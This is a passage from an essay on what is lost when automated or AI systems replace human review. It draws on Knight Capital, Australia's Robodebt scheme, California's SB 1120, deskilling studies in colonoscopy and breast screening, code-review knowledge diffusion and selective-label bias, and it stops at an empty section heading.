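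Green would hold the agency accountable instead. Before using an algorithm, the agency would have to justify the choice, show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and let the public examine and approve the plan. This puts responsibility on the people who decide whether to use the system, who usually have far more control over it than the person who signs its outputs.

The same reasoning applies when no person approves individual decisions. If a manager chose the AI reviewer, decided how to test it and set the conditions under which it can approve a change, that manager can reasonably answer for those choices. The manager may not be able to explain a particular approval, so the company would also need good records and someone with time to investigate complaints. Neither this arrangement nor a signature from someone who never looks at the code would recreate the care an author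 takes when a colleague is about to read it.

Green's argument is weaker where a human check catches many errors, even if it misses others. In Michigan, fraud findings that a person had reviewed were wrong about half as often as the fully automated ones. If the reviewers caused even part of that difference, removing them before the state had fixed the system would have hurt people.

### California's answer

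California has tried to make the clinician's review a real one. Its Physicians Make Decisions Act (SB 1120), in force since 1 January 2025, covers health plans and insurers that use AI, algorithms or other software to help decide whether care is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may make that decision.

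A rule that only required a doctor to make the decision wouldn't have stopped Cigna's batch denials, since a doctor had signed each one. SB 1120 demands more because it requires the clinician to review and consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. The software, which regulators can inspect, must also take such individual information into account and can't rely only on data about groups.

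The law doesn't restrict approvals in the same way, so an insurer can let software approve a claim that no doctor has seen. This makes sense if wrongful denials are the main worry, and it saves doctors' time for cases where a patient stands to lose something. But the law sets no minimum time for a review and no limit on how many denials one doctor can sign in a day. To enforce it against an insurer whose doctors open each file for a few seconds, regulators would have to show that those doctors hadn't really considered the files.

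## What did waiting for a reviewer hold back?

Cigna's doctors could deny more than 300,000 claims in two months because they spent about a second on each. At ten minutes each, the same denials would have taken 50,000 hours, or about two months' work for 150 full-time doctors. So even reviewers who never refuse anything limit how many actions an organisation can take, as long as they actually review each one.

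Waiting for a reviewer also gives other people time to object before a change takes effect. If the rounding change at the payments company waits until the afternoon, an engineer on another team may see it in the queue and point out something the reviewer might never have considered, that the accountants close the month's books that evening.

If every change waits four hours and the reviewers keep up, as many changes take effect each day as would without the wait, but four hours later. This gap makes the product safer only if somebody uses it to find a problem. The limit helps even when nobody is looking for problems, because fewer mistakes can take effect before people discover the first ones.

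### How many undetected mistakes are in effect?

Some mistakes get past any reviewer, and people discover them only later. Suppose a company merges 100 code changes a day, 2% of them are faulty, and each faulty change goes undetected for three days. Two new faulty changes arrive each day. People have already found the ones that arrived more than three days ago, so the undetected ones are those from the last three days, which makes six. In general:

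*faulty actions in effect but undetected = rate of action × share faulty × time to detection*

If some faults take longer to find than others, the formula uses the average time. The formula is a case of Little's law, a result about queues that John Little proved in 1961. It gives a long-run average when the three quantities are fairly steady.

The first quantity can change quickly. The AI company Anthropic (2026) reported merging an average of around 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day by September. The table combines these rates with an assumed fault rate and detection time, which were chosen for illustration and not measured by Anthropic.

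| Changes merged per day | Share faulty | Time to detection | Faulty changes in effect but undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 1% | 2 days | 50 |
| 30,000 | 1% | 2 days | 600 |
| 30,000 | 1% | 4 hours | 50 |
| 30,000 | 0.083% | 2 days | 50 |
| 30,000 | 0.5% | 8 hours | 50 |

With twelve times as many changes, the number of undetected faults rises from 50 to 600. To get back to 50, the company would have to find faults in four hours instead of two days, or let through one faulty change in 1,200 instead of one in 100. It could also combine smaller improvements, as in the last row.

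The September rate is probably too high for a typical day. According to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Anthropic's published chart shows about 17,000 merges a day in early September and a peak of 30,401 on 9 September. At a steady 17,000 a day, the same assumptions give 340 undetected faults, and the company would need to find each one in about seven hours to get back to 50.

An average detection time can also hide the faults that matter most. Suppose people find 99 out of 100 faults in one day, but the last one takes 100 days. The average is about two days, yet at any moment roughly half of the undetected faults are the kind that takes 100 days to find. Better tests that catch the easy faults in an hour would not find these any sooner.

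The formula also doesn't measure harm, since it counts a misspelt label and a security hole as one fault each. And it treats the three quantities as independent, when a higher rate of change may well make faults harder to find, because the people who investigate them have limited time too.

One company's experience suggests that the share of faulty changes doesn't fall by itself as the volume rises. Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* describes how the company, which makes tools for monitoring software, roughly doubled its merges on peak weekdays as its engineers delegated more work to AI. Incidents averaged about 18.5 a quarter in 2024. In the first quarter of 2026 there were 32, or 1.7 times as many, while the company was merging about 2.5 times as many changes. Incidents had grown more slowly than changes, but in the second quarter they reached 53, or 2.9 times the 2024 average, although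 the volume of changes had barely moved.

Honeycomb concludes that its incidents are growing about as fast as its changes. Two quarters at one company is thin evidence, especially since Honeycomb also hired engineers and reorganised its work in that period. It reports no spectacular failure caused by AI, and credits this to safeguards that keep each failure small. But the extra incidents strained the teams that handled them.

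Removing one limit on the rate of changes may expose another. Anthropic writes that every bottleneck it removes immediately leads to more code, and that the bottleneck is now the infrastructure for storing, building and testing that code. The capacity of those systems limits the number of changes, but it is unrelated to how quickly anyone can find the faulty ones.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

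A single undetected fault that acts quickly can cripple a company. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August it lost more than $460 million because of a faulty software installation. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, investigated, and Knight accepted the resulting order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), without admitting or denying its findings.

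Knight used software that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. Knight was adding code to it for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange, which would start on 1 August. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, an old function Knight hadn't used since 2003, and it reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on.

Power Peg had also become unsafe to run. It used to count the shares it had traded and stop when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and didn't test Power Peg again. If anyone turned it on after that, it would keep trading indefinitely.

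Starting on 27 July, Knight installed the new code on its eight servers in stages, but a technician missed one, which still had Power Peg on it. No second technician checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check.

At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system at Knight began sending staff emails that mentioned an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts and staff didn't generally read them, so nobody used the 89 minutes they had to fix the server before it did any damage.

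When the market opened, 212 customer orders reached the eighth server. Over about 45 minutes, it turned them into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 1,500 trades a second. Senior staff saw a large position building up in one of the firm's accounts at the opening but couldn't quickly tell where it came from. Knight had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, so its engineers looked for the problem while the program kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. This made things worse because those servers still held the old function, which new orders now triggered.

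Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute. Under the formula, it had only one faulty installation in effect. Its staff noticed something wrong almost at once but took 45 minutes to stop it. The damage therefore depends on when somebody stops the faulty action, which may be long after somebody notices it.

The SEC found that a written procedure requiring "a simple double-check" of the installation could have prevented the event. That seems right, although a second technician might still have missed the server that was skipped. Comparing eight servers is much easier than finding a subtle error in unfamiliar code, and the technician would have had several days to do it. But a program could also have made the comparison, so the event doesn't show that the check needed a second person.

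It is less clear what a person could have done after 9:30. The SEC observed that the speed of automated trading can "turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". A trader who misread an instruction and placed one wrong order a minute would have placed 45 in the same 45 minutes, and a colleague might have interrupted after the third.

### Limits that work without a person

The SEC had already tried to deal with this danger. Investors traditionally traded through a broker, who passed their orders to an exchange and could stop a bad one. By 2010, computers were sending most orders in milliseconds. Some large customers used their broker's identification code to send orders directly to the exchange, sometimes without any screening by the broker. The industry called this "naked" access, and the broker remained legally responsible for every order.

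In November 2010 the SEC (2010) adopted the Market Access Rule, which banned the practice. Brokers had to set financial limits in advance, and their systems had to apply those limits automatically before an order reached the exchange and block orders that appeared to be mistakes. The rule didn't require an employee to approve each order, which would have been impractical at that speed. Brokers had to run these controls themselves, with limited exceptions, and check regularly that they worked.

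The rule also covered brokers trading on their own account, and Knight was violating it in August 2012. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could stop an order. Knight's main monitoring tool depended on people watching it and sent no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure. It didn't display the limits either, so the person watching had to know them.

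Knight built up about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions. At its average pace, it would have passed $2 million in about one second. An automatic limit could have taken effect in that time, but a person could not have reacted. So the Market Access Rule is a good example of a limit that can work better without human review, as long as somebody connects it.

The rule still required a broker's chief executive to certify each year that the firm's controls complied. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012 without noticing that it mistakenly stated only that Knight had "processes" for complying.

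### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme removed human checks from decisions that needed much more judgement than deciding whether a trading account had passed its limit. The scheme tried to recover welfare payments from people who had supposedly under-reported their income. A public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes examined it in the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023).

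The Department of Human Services had long compared the income people reported to it with the income their employers reported to the tax office. A mismatch didn't prove that someone owed money, so officers had to investigate before the department could demand repayment. Each year they investigated about 20,000 files with the largest mismatches and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the person and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to give more detail.

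Under Robodebt, the department used a computer system to ask people to explain the mismatch online. If they didn't reply or couldn't explain it, the system often spread the income their employer had reported for the year evenly over the fortnights. This could produce a debt where none existed, because the law based each payment on what the person had earned in that fortnight.

Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of a year, then lost their job and lived on benefits for the second half. Averaging their A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights would give A$1,000 for each. They would appear to have been earning while they were unemployed, and so to have claimed benefits they weren't entitled to.

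In September 2016 the department moved from a limited release with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 notifications a week. Officers had previously reviewed about that many files in a year. Many of the notifications led to debts. By late January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

The government had planned to pursue 866,857 possible overpayments from just three financial years. At the old pace, officers would have needed about 43 years to review them all, which could be an argument for automation. That pace had also forced the department to choose the cases most likely to be worth pursuing. The Royal Commission thought the files already reviewed had probably yielded most of the money owed from those years.

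The department also made the people who received the notices do the checking. They had to prove what they had earned up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Many never replied, because they had moved house or didn't understand what the department wanted. The department deliberately left the responsible team's telephone number off the letters to push people online.

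In December 2016 and January 2017, newspapers and social media carried many reports of demonstrably wrong debts, of families who received demands at Christmas, and of a young man's suicide. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community organisations, wrote to the responsible minister in December explaining why averaging produced wrong results. Holmes concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically changed the scheme at the start of 2017. The government continued to raise debts from averaged income alone until November 2019.

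People had therefore detected the fault within about three months, but the government took nearly three more years to stop. Lawyers at a separate department, Social Services, had warned in 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. Members of an appeals tribunal later cancelled individual debts because averaging alone couldn't prove them. The Department of Human Services corrected those cases and carried on with the rest. Holmes also found that officials had acted dishonestly to conceal the scheme's lack of a legal basis. Australia's anti-corruption commission, the NACC (2026), has since concluded that two of the six people referred to it engaged in serious corrupt conduct.

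The Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The government repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. The system was intended to avoid human contact, but the department had to bring in many temporary staff to answer questions about it, which is partly why the promised savings did not materialise.

The missing officers were only part of the cause, because the scheme also changed what counted as evidence of a debt. A version that staff ran by hand in 2015 already relied on the employers' figures when people didn't respond, and officers following that rule would have made the same kind of mistake. But if they had still investigated only 20,000 cases a year, far fewer people would have received a wrongful demand before the courts ruled out the method.

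### Isn't most waiting a waste?

Most actions are harmless, and delaying them holds up useful work. The formula for undetected faults also applies to this idle work. The number of changes waiting for review is the rate of change multiplied by the average wait. A company that produces 30,000 changes a day and reviews them in four hours has 5,000 finished changes waiting at any moment. If reviews take 20 hours, as they did at some companies in the measurements that Google compared with its own, 25,000 are waiting. Some of those will be improvements that customers need, and by the time a reviewer has a question, the people who made the changes will have moved on to other work.

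Reviewing the changes is also expensive. At five minutes each, 30,000 changes would take 2,500 hours, so the company would need more than 300 people reviewing all day. It could easily spend more on reviewing than the faults would have cost.

Slow review can even leave more faults in effect. Suppose engineers find each faulty change in two days, but the correction waits another day for a reviewer. Each fault then does damage for three days instead of two, so 50% more faults are in effect at any moment. A team that cares about safety should want its reverts to go through quickly.

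So the objection is right about much of the waiting in an ordinary review queue. For most of those hours, nobody is examining the change, and often only its author knows it exists. That is a reason not to let the length of a queue decide how fast an organisation acts, but it doesn't show that the organisation should act as fast as its computers allow.

A limit that depends on reviewers' spare time has little to do with risk. It tightens when a colleague goes on holiday and loosens when the company hires, and it can delay a spelling correction as long as a change to the payment system. It also loosens under pressure without anyone deciding to relax it. Jeffrey Stephan's employer could process more affidavits without announcing an increase, because he could sign faster.

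By contrast, an organisation that chooses its own limit can base it on how much undetected error it will tolerate. If the payments company accepts 50 undetected faults at any one time, 1% of its changes are faulty and it takes two days to find a fault, it can merge 2,500 changes a day. If it learns to find faults in one day, it can merge 5,000. The company can also set a separate limit for its riskiest code, or restrict a new change to 1% of customers until it has seen the results.

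Organisations already use limits and delays of this kind. In 2010, US regulators approved trial rules that paused trading in certain shares if the price moved by 10% within five minutes, which gave people time to find out why. Honeycomb froze merges around two events in May 2026, which helped to lower its weekday average from 47.9 merges in April to 36.0. The average rose again once the freezes ended. Meta has built daily caps and landing delays into its AI-run review pipeline. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the welfare agency give people ample opportunity to challenge a debt before sending it for collection, and generally not pursue a debt while they dispute it. That delay gives the person best placed to find a mistake time to look for it.

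A good limit is hard to choose. A company may not know its fault rate, since it can count only the faults it has found. Managers who can set a limit can also raise it when it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic describes the demand for merging code as "practically infinite", which suggests that the pressure to raise it could be strong. The limit also has to apply to the right quantity. A cap on money at risk would have suited Knight, but a cap on the size of a debt would have let most Robodebt demands through, because each was small by a government's standards.

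A cap on the number of demands would have worked better, if the department had raised it only after checking the early results. It could have done this with its 2015 trials, which showed that only about 40% of people got in touch, so the system would probably average the income of most of those who didn't. The department expanded the scheme without properly evaluating the trials.

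## What do people stop learning when they stop reviewing?

People learn from review only if they read the individual changes themselves, whereas an organisation can limit how fast it acts without anyone reading them. Reviewing can keep an expert in practice, turn a novice into an expert and show people parts of a system that they didn't build. Most of the evidence on keeping a skill comes from colonoscopy. The evidence from breast screening and surgery is more about acquiring a skill, and the evidence from software is more about getting to know a system.

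### Do experts get worse when AI assists them?

Deskilling is the loss of a person's ability to do a task unaided after a machine has taken it over or assisted with it. Two studies of deskilling among endoscopists, the doctors who perform colonoscopies, had different results.

In a colonoscopy, the endoscopist moves a camera through the large bowel, looking for growths called polyps. Some are adenomas, which can turn into cancer if they aren't removed. AI software can analyse the video during the procedure and mark anything that looks like a polyp. Like a radiologist or a code reviewer, the endoscopist searches mostly normal material for something that is easy to miss, though they aren't reviewing anybody's decision.

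*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on randomly chosen days. The study compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after it. It excludes the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, when the endoscopists were still getting used to the software.

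Endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

On days when the AI was on, endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than they had found without it a few months earlier. This is hard to explain, because trials have found that such software helps. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, describes a trial in which the software raised detection from 40.4% to 54.8%. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that their endoscopists' unaided performance fell so far that the AI made up only part of the loss. If so, some trials may have overstated the benefit of AI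 by comparing it with doctors whom AI had already made worse.

A simpler explanation is that the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more people from their waiting lists. They did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second. People who had been waiting may have been less likely to have adenomas, and busier endoscopists may have hurried. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long endoscopists spent looking. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for US gastroenterologists, Zhou (2025) concludes that other differences between the patients probably affected the result.

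The fall was also uneven. Detection dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female endoscopists, but only from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men. It dropped furthest at the centres that had started highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of ordinary results to follow unusually good ones even when nothing has changed.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each endoscopist worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. (Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so the disagreement isn't between rival camps.)

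| | Budzyń and colleagues, Poland | Pedersen and colleagues, Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced |
| When they worked unaided | On days between AI-assisted days | After the AI had gone |
| What counted as a detection | At least one adenoma or cancer | At least one polyp that the endoscopist judged to be 5 mm or larger |
| Unaided detection before AI | 28.4% | Experienced 28.3%, inexperienced 31.9% |
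| Unaided detection afterwards | 22.4% | Experienced 27.2%, inexperienced 36.3% |
| Main weakness | Patients and workload changed at about the same time | No comparison group, and little data on some novices in the last phase |

The Norwegian novices, who had each done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies, found polyps in 31.9% of patients at first, 39.5% while the AI was on, and 36.3% afterwards. The gain that remained afterwards mostly reflects who was working, because three novices with below-average detection rates did only 56 colonoscopies between them in the last phase. It almost disappeared when Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between endoscopists.

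That may itself be worrying. The novices' first and last phases were about 17 months apart on average, and doctors at that stage might be expected to improve with practice. Perhaps the AI slowed their learning, or perhaps detection stops improving early in a career, as some earlier research suggests. The study had no group of novices training without AI, which would have helped to settle this.

The experienced endoscopists' detection rates barely changed in any phase. The AI made no measurable difference even while it was on, so they may not have relied on it, in which case it was unlikely to weaken their skills. The confidence interval is also wide enough to allow a final detection rate anywhere from about 23% to 31%, so the study can't rule out a lasting loss almost as large as the Polish one.

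Both studies could be right, because they measured different situations. The Polish study fits a hospital whose AI fails for an afternoon, leaving doctors suddenly without the help they are used to, while the Norwegian study fits one that gives up AI for good. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once the AI has gone.

If so, the Polish endoscopists may have lost attention more than skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to AI become less focused and feel less responsible when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which viewers moved their eyes less while watching colonoscopy video when AI was marking the polyps. A common proposal for preventing deskilling is to have people regularly work unaided. But the Polish endoscopists did nearly half of their colonoscopies unaided throughout the second period, so if the AI caused the fall, regular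 practice was not enough to prevent it.

A third study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2026), points towards little harm. It followed endoscopists at a single centre from 2021 to 2023. According to Pedersen and colleagues, the endoscopists' unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced, and those with high detection rates improved faster than before. Over three years, though, ordinary gains from experience could hide a loss caused by AI.

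The evidence that AI makes experienced doctors worse is therefore weak, and Sánchez reaches a similar view of the wider research. That evidence is also about AI as an aid, since all of these endoscopists still performed every colonoscopy themselves, watching the screen. A reviewer whom AI replaces stops looking, and may lose more skill than they did. The pilots of Air France flight 447 had little practice at flying by hand at cruising altitude, and suddenly needed to do it. But a lost skill does harm only if someone needs it again, which depends on how often the AI fails and whether people still have to settle the hard cases.

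### Which radiologist does AI replace?

People still settle the hard cases in breast screening. In Denmark, two radiologists read each mammogram, and if they disagree about whether to call the woman back for more tests, a third radiologist, the arbitrator, decides. Most proposals for using AI would have it take over one of the first two readings, so it matters who does them.

*Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* (Kühl, Elhakim and colleagues, 2023) covers 249,402 screenings from southern Denmark between 2014 and 2018. Denmark has no rule about who reads first, but the less experienced radiologists usually do. Radiologists with under five years' experience of reading screening mammograms did 56.5% of first readings, while those with ten years or more did 68.0% of second readings and 90.9% of arbitrations.

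First readers identified 63.5% of the cancers that were found by the next screening or within two years, and second readers identified 67.8%. A commercial AI system, set to raise false alarms as often as the first readers, identified 62.6%. It performed about as well as the first readers but found partly different cancers.

Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues (2024), in *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, used the same screenings to simulate three ways of bringing in the AI. All three roughly halved the number of readings that people had to do:

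| Role of the AI | Fall in human readings | Change in the share of cancers detected |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces the first reader | 48.8% | No clear change |
| Replaces the second reader | 48.7% | Down 1.6 percentage points |
| Decides the clearest cases alone and leaves the rest to two people | 49.7% | Up 1.3 percentage points |

Danish guidelines don't allow AI to replace both readers, so Elhakim and colleagues conclude that replacing the first reader is the feasible option. Denmark's health authorities had already recommended this if research supported it. For today's patients, it makes sense to replace the less accurate reader.

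It makes less sense for future patients, because first reading is where many radiologists learn. Kühl and colleagues ask how radiologists without that experience would become accurate enough to maintain the standard of double reading. Their figures show how much practice each group would lose if everyone otherwise kept their present role:

| Experience of reading screening mammograms | First readings | Second readings | Readings lost if AI reads first | Readings lost if AI reads second |
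|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 years | 140,972 | 79,323 | 64% | 36% |
| 5 to 9 years | 78,755 | 382 | Over 99% | Under 1% |
| 10 years or more | 29,601 | 169,697 | 15% | 85% |

Radiologists in the middle group would lose almost all of their practice just before they would normally become second readers and arbitrators. In the simulation, replacing the first reader with AI also raised the share of screenings that went to arbitration from about 3% to 4%, because the AI and the remaining radiologist disagreed more often than two radiologists had. The programme would therefore need about a third more judgements from its most experienced radiologists, while fewer radiologists would have the chance to gain that experience.

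A screening programme could avoid this by letting AI replace the second reader, or by giving more of the remaining readings to novices. But that would be worse for patients. In the simulation, replacing the second reader instead of the first led to about 45 fewer detected cancers over the four years. That would be hard to justify to the women being screened, particularly if radiologists can learn in some other way.

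Patients have also benefited from AI in practice. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading. Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and their reading workload was 44% lower. The need to train radiologists does not justify giving up that improvement, so screening programmes will have to find other ways for them to practise.

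### How much practice does a reader need?

Radiologists who read more mammograms each year tend to be more accurate, so some authorities set a minimum. Britain's screening programme expects its readers to examine at least 5,000 cases a year, while US rules require only 960 in two years. The gap suggests that nobody knows exactly how much practice is enough.

In Norway's screening programme, AI could push radiologists below the stricter of these standards. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) reports that 95 radiologists read about 247,000 screenings in 2024, each of them twice. That is an average of about 5,200 readings per radiologist. If AI took over one reading of each mammogram, the average would fall to about 2,600. The programme could restore it by using half as many radiologists, but then fewer people would have the skill, and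 the programme would be more vulnerable to retirements.

Those radiologists would save little time. Hovda and colleagues allowed one minute for each reading, more than the 41-second average they measured. Even so, replacing one reader would save only 3.3 full-time years of work nationwide and cut screen reading from 9% to 4.5% of breast radiologists' total work. They spend most of their time on other tasks, such as examining women who have symptoms.

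Mammograms are so quick to read that replacing the lost practice would take little time. A programme could give each of ten learners 2,600 extra readings a year for about a tenth of the time that the AI saves. They could read old mammograms with known outcomes and learn at once whether they had missed a cancer, which might take two years to find out in live screening.

If AI clears the low-risk mammograms and radiologists see only the rest, they lose their exposure to normal breasts. Kühl and colleagues say that seeing many normal images helps radiologists tell harmless images from suspicious ones. A training set made up of interesting cancers would have the same fault. Radiologists might also concentrate less on a training set because no patient depends on the answer.

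### Learning when nobody needs your help

A novice first reader has one advantage over someone practising on old mammograms, because the screening programme needs the novice's reading. Matthew Beane's *Shadow Learning* (2019) describes what happened to trainee surgeons in the United States when their help became optional. Beane spent two years observing traditional and robotic surgery at five sites and studied how trainees learned at 13 leading teaching hospitals.

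In traditional open surgery, the surgeon needs an assistant. A trainee begins with simple tasks, such as holding tissue out of the way, and takes over harder parts of the operation as they improve. A surgical robot lets a senior surgeon control several instruments from a console and do most of the operation without help. Letting a trainee take over makes the operation slower and riskier, and the surgeon now gains little from it, so many trainees have spent their time watching.

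Only a minority became competent with the robot, and they did so in ways their hospitals didn't officially approve of. They specialised in robotic surgery early, which weakened their general training. They rehearsed on simulators and studied videos when their teachers thought they should be learning from real operations. They also took opportunities to operate near the limits of their ability with little supervision. Beane called this "shadow learning", and found that it left the profession with narrowly trained surgeons and too few experts to meet demand.

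The robots had no AI, so the cause was the change in who did the work. The same could happen to junior programmers. A company that merges code on an AI reviewer's approval can still invite them to read the changes, but they have their own deadlines and no colleague is waiting for their answer any more. The most eager will probably read the changes anyway, and their managers may conclude from these few that the company still trains people well, much as a teaching hospital could point to the minority of trainees who succeed.

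Review was never complete training, and AI may teach some people faster than review did. A junior programmer can ask an AI system to explain a change at any hour and as many times as they like, which few senior colleagues would allow. But the Norwegian novices found more polyps with AI and showed no lasting improvement without it, so better work with AI's help doesn't prove that someone has learned to do it alone.

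### Who knows what is in the code?

Review also teaches people about the particular system they work on. A programmer can be good at reading code in general and still not know which routine rounds the currency amounts, or why it rounds half a cent to the nearest even digit.

Rigby and Bird (2013), in *Convergent Software Peer Review Practices*, measured how many more files developers encounter because of review. For each developer, they compared the number of files the person had edited with the number the person had edited or reviewed. The typical developer on Google's Chromium OS had edited 24 files and had edited or reviewed 43. Without review, that developer would have known 19 fewer files, or 44% fewer.

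In the other four projects measured, review also raised the number of files a typical developer knew about, by 66% at Android, 100% at Microsoft's search engine Bing, 122% at Microsoft Office and 150% at Microsoft's SQL Server database.

The measure counts a file as one someone "knew about" if they had a chance to learn about it. Someone who approved a one-line edit counts as knowing about the whole file, even if they barely looked at it. The typical review on these projects drew three or four comments, so people usually discussed the change, but that doesn't show how much of the file they took in.

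What one reviewer learns can also reach other people. Suppose the reviewer of the rounding change learns about the accountants' rule on Monday. On Tuesday they mention it while reviewing a colleague's invoice code, and on Wednesday that colleague passes it on in a third review. *The upper bound of information diffusion in code review* (Dorner, Mendez and colleagues, 2023) simulates this process using records of real reviews at Microsoft, Spotify and the travel company Trivago. It treats each review as a chance for participants to exchange information and traces how far a piece of information could travel through later reviews.

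At Spotify and Trivago, information from an average participant could reach between 72% and 85% of all participants within four weeks. At Microsoft, which is much larger, it could reach up to about 11,000 people. It typically got from one person to another in fewer than five steps and less than five days. *The Capability of Code Review as a Communication Network* (2025) repeated the measurement on open-source projects and found that none did better than the best of the companies. The highest figure was at Android, where a participant could reach at most 78% of the others.

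These figures are a best case, because the simulation assumes that people pass on everything they have heard in every review they join, which nobody does. Dorner, Mendez and Zabardast (2024) acknowledged in *Measuring Information Diffusion in Code Review at Spotify*, their plan for a later study, that no research had yet confirmed the theory that review spreads information in this way. They proposed to test it by checking how often the links developers had made between reviews connected different people, teams and parts of the program.

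If an AI system reviews every change, the author is the only person in each review, and this human network disappears. The information may still reach people in another way. An AI reviewer that can search past reviews could tell the invoice code's author about the accountants' rule when it matters, and would probably do so more reliably than a chain of three colleagues. For many everyday questions, this would be an improvement.

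It helps less when people don't know what to ask. Knight Capital's engineers added to the firm's losses by removing the new code, evidently without realising that this would trigger the old function. A colleague who remembered that function might have stopped them, and an AI system that had read all of the code might have warned them within seconds. But nobody at Knight had used the function for nine years, and people forget code and leave companies, so a review in 2003 would not have guaranteed that anyone remembered it in 2012.

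The loss is more serious when AI also writes the code. If a person writes a change and AI reviews it, the author still has some idea of what it does, but if AI does both, perhaps nobody does. For many of the agent-written changes Agarwal and colleagues examined, the only person who looked at the change was the developer who had set the agent to work. If that developer stops looking too, the typical Chromium OS developer's 43 files could shrink to the few they happen to open for other reasons.

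People can't solve this by reading everything. At a company that merges 30,000 changes a day, a programmer who reviewed ten of them would see one in 3,000. The company would have to decide which parts of its software somebody must understand, and give particular people time to read the changes to those parts. To help it choose, it could use Rigby and Bird's measure to list the files that no current employee has edited or reviewed, and start with files whose code moves customers' money.

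## Where does an automated reviewer's feedback come from once people stop judging?

When people stop reviewing, they also stop producing the judgements that automated reviewers learn from. Each time a reviewer approves, edits or rejects a change, they leave a record of what a competent person thought of it. A company can train an AI reviewer on some of these records and use the rest to test whether its decisions match the human ones.

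*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) reports a trial in a large undergraduate course where teaching assistants could keep or override an AI system's judgements of students' writing. They kept 88.7% and overrode the rest. The paper suggests using their edits to improve the AI. If the AI had sent its feedback straight to the students, it would have had no edits to learn from.

The judgements that the assistants kept are harder to interpret, because someone who agreed after careful thought leaves the same entry as someone who approved without examining. For example, an AI trained on Cigna's batch denials would mostly have learned to copy the list used to select the claims.

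### The cases nobody examined

Even careful reviewers supply the right answer (the label) for only some cases, because people learn it only for cases that someone examined or acted on. This is called the problem of selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of a judge who keeps a defendant in jail before trial. Nobody then finds out whether the defendant would have come back to court.

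In AI review, the unlabelled cases are mostly the ones the machine clears. If nobody checks them, people find an error the machine missed only if it causes harm that somebody notices and traces back to the error.

Suppose the payments company's AI reviewer examines 1,000 code changes, 20 of them faulty. It flags 50 for a person to read, and that person finds 12 faults. The other eight are among the 950 changes that the AI cleared. If three of them cause visible trouble, the company will count 15 faults and conclude that its AI caught 80% of them, when it really caught 60%. If the company then retrains the AI on these records, they will include the five undiscovered faults as examples of good code.

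Some statistical methods for reducing the problem rely on having several people decide. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the differences between loan officers or judges. One officer might approve an applicant another would reject, so if applicants reach officers more or less at random, the lenient officers' records show something about the people strict officers turn away. A single AI model that decides every case removes this variation, unless the company adds some on purpose.

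The people deciding may also know things that aren't in the data. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains what a model learns in that situation. A lender wants the probability that an applicant will repay, given the applicant's recorded details (*P*(repays | details)). But it has outcomes only for applicants an officer approved, so the model estimates *P*(repays | details, officer approved). The two can differ a lot if the officer was good at spotting trouble that the recorded details didn't show. The model's predictions then depend on the officer's judgement, and they can go wrong once the officer no longer screens applicants.

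### When lenders stopped asking

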